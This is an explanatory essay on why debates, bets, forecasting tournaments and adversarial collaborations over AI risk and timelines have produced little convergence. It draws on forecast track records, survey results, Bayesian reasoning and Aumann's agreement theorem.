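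One reader of the statement asked both sides what they might see in the next two or three years that would change their minds most. The reader also asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples rather than 10,000. This is a promising test, because if AI could pick up unfamiliar jobs that quickly, a shortage of real-world data would no longer hold it back much. Toner and colleagues also recommend measuring how much data AI needs to learn a new task, which researchers could do years before anyone builds a superintelligence. The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams said they were still working together on measures that could distinguish their two futures.

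The statement was most useful for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor consider shared policies more important than shared beliefs, and expect even the easy ones to be hard to put into practice. A legislator who reads the list can support audits and whistleblower protection without deciding who is right about 2035. One reader was glad that nobody could now cite the experts' disagreement as a reason to abandon all caution. But the list leaves out the hardest policy question, which is whether governments should take drastic action to stop or slow the development of superintelligence.

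### How the scenario's forecasts did

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in February 2026, puts progress on the scenario's measurable forecasts for 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judges most of the other forecasts to be on schedule. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

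The overall figure depends a good deal on how they calculated it. The average over the 15 individual forecasts was 75 per cent and the median was 84, but seven of the forecasts concerned computing power. The authors preferred to average by category, which gave them a worse grade. These were some of the individual results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best score was 72 per cent when they wrote. They predicted 85 by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5.
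- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months late.
- The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- They had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They now thought the lead was two months at most.

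A writer on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research only 17 per cent as much as predicted, and that the 65 per cent mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. This is a serious objection, because everything in the scenario after 2026 depends on this speed-up. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the time of publication.

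By August the group estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted getting a political forecast wrong. In the scenario, China begins to merge its AI projects in mid-2026, but they had seen no sign of this. The error fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. They had already made this point about a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They called its technical forecasts "eerily accurate", and Kokotajlo had conceded that its social forecasts did poorly.

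However, the grades are weak evidence about which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor published no competing numbers, so nobody can calculate how much the results favor either side. A technology can also advance as fast as *AI 2027* predicts for two years and still take decades to change the economy.

### The survey of 2025 forecasts

Around the end of 2024, the group AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The median forecasts were good on benchmarks and worse on money and public opinion:

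| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
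| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, but only 58 per cent of the ranges for revenue contained it. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI thinks most people did not expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

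Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Those who expected this before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39 per cent of the time.

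Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. Two people with their views could make identical forecasts for 2025 and still disagree about 2035.

Epoch AI compared respondents' scores by their timelines but not by their views on risk. A comparison by risk would have been lopsided, because three quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Ninety per cent expected the machines by 2040, so few respondents thought like Narayanan and Kapoor. FRI's tournament, which had many more sceptics, found almost no link between accuracy and estimates of risk.

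Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between making a product available and people changing how they work, so in their view the revenue figures do not necessarily count against slow adoption. They noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. They also wrote that each side seemed to become more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence came in.

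### A sharper disagreement in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution was five months ahead of their scenario. In February it had been one of their least accurate predictions. They all now expected that, unless developers deliberately slowed down, AI working alone would probably become better at AI research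 in 2027 than the best human team without AI. The evidence is shaky, since METR would not have been surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own a month earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor were meanwhile reaching nearly opposite conclusions. Their list of 2026 essays includes one from June arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, and one from August arguing, based on two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In April they had also helped launch CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks.

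The two groups now have a near-term disagreement of the kind they couldn't find in July 2025. If AI can run a leading company's research without people by the end of 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote commits them to becoming less confident in their thesis. If it can't, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, everyone who wrote the November forecast will have been wrong about something they considered likely. Neither group appears to have offered the other a public bet on it.

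## Why the attempts produced so little convergence

In the seven attempts, people's views seldom moved far towards those of their opponents. The people whose views moved furthest were mostly reacting to something other than an opponent's argument.

| Attempt | Method | Stake | Crux found? | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment conversations, 2021 | Moderated online chat | Reputation | Two promising ones, but no agreed test | Ngo went about 15% of the way to Yudkowsky; Shah and Yudkowsky reported no overall change |
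| Takeoff dispute, 2021–22 | Chat and a search for bets | Reputation | One for Christiano, hardly one for Yudkowsky | Each conceded a piece of evidence and kept his main view |
| Olympiad bet, 2022–25 | Public bet | One bit of credit against an eighth of a bit | No, only a clear disagreement | Christiano conceded; neither man has said how far his views moved |
| Bets on timelines, growth and extinction | Public bets | From $10 to $240,000 on one side | Mostly no | Barnett's median for transformative AI went from 2070 to 2047; no known change on extinction |
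| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Forecasting in teams | Cash prizes | No | AI experts went from 6% to 3%, superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Forum, video calls, joint questions | Hourly pay | Yes, but worth only about 5% of the gap | The concerned went from 25% to 20%, sceptics from 0.10% to 0.12% |
| Joint statement, 2025 | Workshop and joint article | Reputation | One for Narayanan and Kapoor only | None reported on the main question |

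Several of the clearest shifts in view came from looking directly at evidence. Christiano read old exam papers, Barnett read the MATH problems, and the superforecasters in FRI's later panel watched AI improve. Ngo is the main exception. He credited most of his shift to Yudkowsky's arguments.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Opponents misunderstood each other, sometimes for days. Shah and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other over "corrigibility", as did Alexander and his opponents Narayanan and Kapoor over forecasting.

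Clearing up a misunderstanding rarely changed anyone's conclusion. Shah later explained MIRI's view well enough to satisfy Soares but remained far more optimistic than MIRI. The sceptics of 2023 disagreed with the other side even though they could list its best arguments. Kokotajlo and Narayanan looked for common ground as early as November 2024, in a mediated conversation on Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, and they still expect opposite futures.

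*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) also provides evidence from people who took no part in these attempts. It analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series, had said about AI. It used language models to break each opinion into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and then to compare every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic.

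On existential risk, 82 per cent of the pairs had conclusions that one person could not consistently hold both of. On AI's effect on human relationships, the figure was 26 per cent, because the optimists and pessimists were often making claims about different things. So people who argue about extinction mostly do contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that most of these guests never spoke to one another, and that a real conversation might have resolved some of the contradictions.

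### Similar forecasts for the next few years

Yudkowsky and Christiano extrapolated the same trends, and both groups behind the joint statement expected AI to look fairly normal until strong AGI was close. Events before then could therefore give little evidence for one side over the other.

The podcast study fits this explanation well. It separates root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. On existential risk, claims about current facts made up almost 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the root disagreements. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of the root disagreements and forecasts 26 per cent, both well above their shares of the premises. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of AI and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI's abilities to develop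 gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure allows no second attempt, so a history of successful countermeasures does little to reassure him.

Even researchers who work with the same data can disagree widely about when AI will transform the economy. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett and Erdil both started from the observation that AI was strong at mathematics and code but weak at acting independently. Barnett expected the transformation in 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 to 35 years or more.

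But the two sides' near-term forecasts sometimes differed. In the 2022 tournament, the experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters, yet forecasters' accuracy had almost no relation to their estimates of long-run risk. The two groups of 2023 also disagreed about what evaluators would find by 2030, but learning the answer would barely narrow the gap between their risk estimates. Similar forecasts help explain why events have settled so little, but not why months of argument settled so little. Even when forecasts differ, testing them is not much use unless the result would change participants' views on the risk.

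### Questions that somebody can settle

A bet needs a question that can be resolved, and such questions often have little bearing on the disagreement about AI risk. The olympiad bet mainly tested an intuition about theorem proving, and none of Barnett's seven milestones measured danger.

Consciousness researchers have run into the same difficulty with far better instruments. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports a large experiment on two rival theories. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's proponents locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information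 widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is especially important.

Proponents of integrated information theory and workspace theory agreed in advance with a group of neutral researchers on three predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then showed 256 people faces, objects and letters while recording their brain activity by three methods. They found neither the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicts nor the burst of prefrontal activity that workspace theory predicts when an image disappears.

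The neutral researchers declined to name a winner, and each side wrote its own interpretation. Workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. This was partly foreseeable because nobody could directly test the mathematical core of either theory. The experiment instead tested claims about where and when the relevant brain activity occurs, and as Ferrante and colleagues point out, a theorist can revise those claims and keep the core. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another adversarial collaboration, adds that researchers who insist on a prediction from every theory may test something peripheral to all of them.

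This explanation fits the AI bets much better than the AI conversations. In 2021 Ngo, Shah and Yudkowsky didn't have to choose measurable questions. They directly discussed whether a capable AI would have dangerous goals, and they finished about as far apart as they had started. FRI's question about explosive growth by 2070 wasn't peripheral either, but participants couldn't agree on whether such growth would be good or bad news.

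### Different starting points

In both the 2023 collaboration and the joint statement, one side argued from how slowly the world has usually changed, and the other gave reasons to expect a break from that pattern. Koçak and colleagues describe a similar split in the podcast debate on existential risk. In their summary, optimists tend to treat AI as something people design, which therefore lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, while pessimists treat it as a process whose abilities and failures its makers can't foresee.

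Starting points matter so much because shared evidence doesn't remove them. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false).

If two people agree on how much more likely an event is when a catastrophe is coming than when it isn't, seeing that event makes them multiply their odds of catastrophe by the same number, and the ratio between their odds stays the same. The final medians from 2023 were 0.12 per cent for the sceptics and 20 per cent for the concerned. If something happens that both groups consider twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming, the sceptics go to 0.24 per cent and the concerned to 33 per cent. The gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 33, even though both groups have reasoned correctly and agreed about the evidence.

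Raising the sceptics' estimate to 20 per cent would take evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, which is 7.7 bits. Shared evidence can bring the two groups' estimates together, but only by making both groups nearly certain.

FRI also found that concerned participants were more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, but this seems a weaker explanation. On the podcast, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small to suggest that only one side reasons in long chains. Yudkowsky and Christiano are both worried about AI and comfortable with abstract arguments, yet they disagreed for months about takeoff.

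Some of the gap may come from asking for a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and that might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you should be of rolling a star, you could reasonably say 1/6, because you know of only one. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6. A sceptic who counts only what the evidence positively supports and a concerned person who counts everything it fails to rule out could therefore give very different numbers from the same evidence. Nobody has checked whether participants did this. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because superforecasters have a lot of practice at giving ordinary probabilities.

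### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people cannot disagree about how likely a claim is if they have the same *prior*, update correctly on the information they receive, and have *common knowledge* of each other's *posteriors*. This holds even if they receive different information. A person's prior is the credences they would have before receiving any private information, and their posterior is their credence in the claim after updating. The posteriors are common knowledge when both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

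The proof is short. Let A be the claim, let P be the set of possible situations that their common knowledge leaves open, and let p be their shared prior. The first person's information divides P into separate cells, and he would know which cell he was in. Since his posterior q₁ is common knowledge, it must be the same in every cell, so

p(A and cell) = q₁ × p(cell).

Adding up the cells gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P). The same reasoning for the second person gives p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P), so q₁ = q₂.

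In Aumann's illustration, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if neither person knows how much evidence the other has. Someone who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3. Each person might then give more weight to their own tosses, and announcing the numbers once may not be enough. But if they keep announcing revised numbers, they will eventually agree.

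FRI's participants nearly met the common knowledge condition. They discussed their forecasts openly for eight weeks, and everyone knew that the two groups were far apart. In 2021 the condition held less well, because Yudkowsky seldom gave a number. But *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004), a review of later work on the theorem, reports that small failures of common knowledge should produce only small disagreements. Versions of the result also hold for people who make some mistakes, or who can't be quite sure that they heard each other correctly. The common prior is the only assumption Cowen and Hanson found that makes a big difference.

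That condition is the one most likely to fail here. The two groups had read and discussed many of the same arguments, so private information can hardly explain a 167-fold difference in their medians. They must have weighed the shared arguments differently.

The differing priors may be about how well people reason rather than about AI. Aumann noted that people who respect each other may still suspect systematic errors in each other's reasoning. Cowen and Hanson think most people start out believing, with little evidence, that they reason better than others, and would criticise the same attitude in anyone else. They therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, by which they mean self-deception rather than lying.

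According to a test in their review, when two honest people with a common prior exchange opinions, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own last one. FRI's participants clearly failed this test, since a concerned participant who had just said 20 per cent could safely predict that a sceptic would give a much lower figure. That doesn't show they were dishonest. Each group had some evidence for trusting its own judgement, because the superforecasters had a forecasting record and many of the concerned had years of specialist work. There was no agreed way to compare these two kinds of evidence.

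*Aumann-agreement is common* objects that people agree in this way all the time wherever they trust each other, and rarely notice because they don't think of it as resolving a disagreement. If a colleague tells you that a meeting has moved to Thursday, you normally just believe it. This seems right, and it means that formal attempts to settle disputes start with a biased sample, because they leave out the questions people have already settled by taking each other's word.

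### Loyalty, reputation and peers

In 2023, each group was waiting for its own peers to change their minds. One tournament participant wondered whether team loyalty played a part, and Christiano suspected that wanting to be consistent had influenced his olympiad forecast.

A survey from March 2026 shows how differently newcomers and experts respond to the same event. Soares, now MIRI's president, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed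 it largely unimpeded.

Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. All the groups, including the experts, had started from similar estimates.

This looks like evidence that people become less willing to change their minds as they become committed, but there may be a more innocent explanation. An expert who has heard an argument twenty times should already have taken it into account, so hearing it again is no reason to change their estimate. The newcomers' changes are harder to defend, because anyone who can predict that a talk will raise their estimate has a reason to raise it beforehand.

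The survey is also weak evidence. One of its two authors was the speaker, there was no comparison group, and there were only ten experts. The audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate beforehand was already around 50 per cent. Audiences for such events often already see AI as a serious risk. Before a 2023 public debate in Canada, 67 per cent of the audience accepted that AI research posed an existential threat, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

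Several cases count against loyalty as the main cause. Barnett and Christiano both conceded in public, and Barnett then began betting on fast progress. The tournament's anonymous usernames should have weakened any concern for reputation, yet its participants barely converged.

People can also give up beliefs they are heavily invested in. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which conversations with an AI, tailored to each person's reasons, substantially and durably lowered belief in conspiracy theories. It finds that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. However, conspiracy theories usually include checkable claims about past events. If disputes about AI risk are mostly about causes and the future, the same method would have fewer such claims to address.

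### Is this peculiar to AI?

Scientists who can run experiments together don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* draws on 29 scholars from 13 projects, none of whom said the results had favoured their opponent more. Five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. The researchers knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. Selection may explain some of this, since scholars whose theories did badly had less reason to answer the survey, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

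Replication Index's blog post *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that the few existing adversarial collaborations show that the method doesn't overcome human bias, and that the two sides often agree only that more research is needed.

At least one recent adversarial collaboration has succeeded. Barbara Mellers, who had arbitrated between Kahneman and Hertwig, worked with Philip Tetlock and others on a dispute about how people judge the share of minority faces in a picture. Both camps knew that people overestimate it, but they disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026) that language models organised the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers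 then refined. Two experiments showed the larger overestimate, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

The researchers didn't compare this with a collaboration that didn't use AI, so nobody knows how much the language models helped. The subject surely helped, because the camps were arguing about a narrow claim, could vary both of the things it mentions, and got clear results. Nobody can run an experiment like that on a catastrophe in 2100. The lack of outright conversions in the AI disputes is therefore ordinary, but those disputes differ in that the participants had no decisive experiment to respond to.

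### How far should anyone have moved?

Perhaps participants changed their minds about as much as they should have. One arbiter of several adversarial collaborations had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but added that "the results so far have not warranted that", because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. FRI's participants spent two months exchanging arguments that many of them already knew. Unless they had learned something surprising, a large shift would have been a sign that they had not thought carefully before.

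The same goes for losing a bet. Someone who correctly gives each of twenty independent events an 8 per cent chance has an 81 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them happen. It would have been strange for Christiano to adopt Yudkowsky's whole outlook over a single bit of evidence.

It is also reasonable to revise the beliefs closest to a failed prediction first, as Barnett did when he changed his timelines but not his view of the danger. A person can abuse this defence, though, by blaming every loss on a peripheral assumption. Christiano guarded against this by saying in advance how he might update, but few of the others did anything similar.

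Slow updating is harder to defend as a response to the fact that the other side disagrees. Each group in 2023 learned that intelligent people had studied the same arguments and reached a very different answer, which is evidence that at least one group had made a serious mistake. If each had given the other's starting median as much weight as its own, both would have ended at about 1.8 per cent by averaging the log odds, or 12.5 per cent by averaging the probabilities. Measured in log odds, the sceptics moved about 6 per cent of the way to 1.8 per cent and the concerned about 10 per cent, and some of that movement was a reaction to the news.

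Neither group had a strong reason to discount the other's views as heavily as it did, because neither group's track record is much evidence of how well it judges long-run risk. A group may still have good reason to think its own judgement better, so it isn't obvious that each should have given the other's views equal weight.
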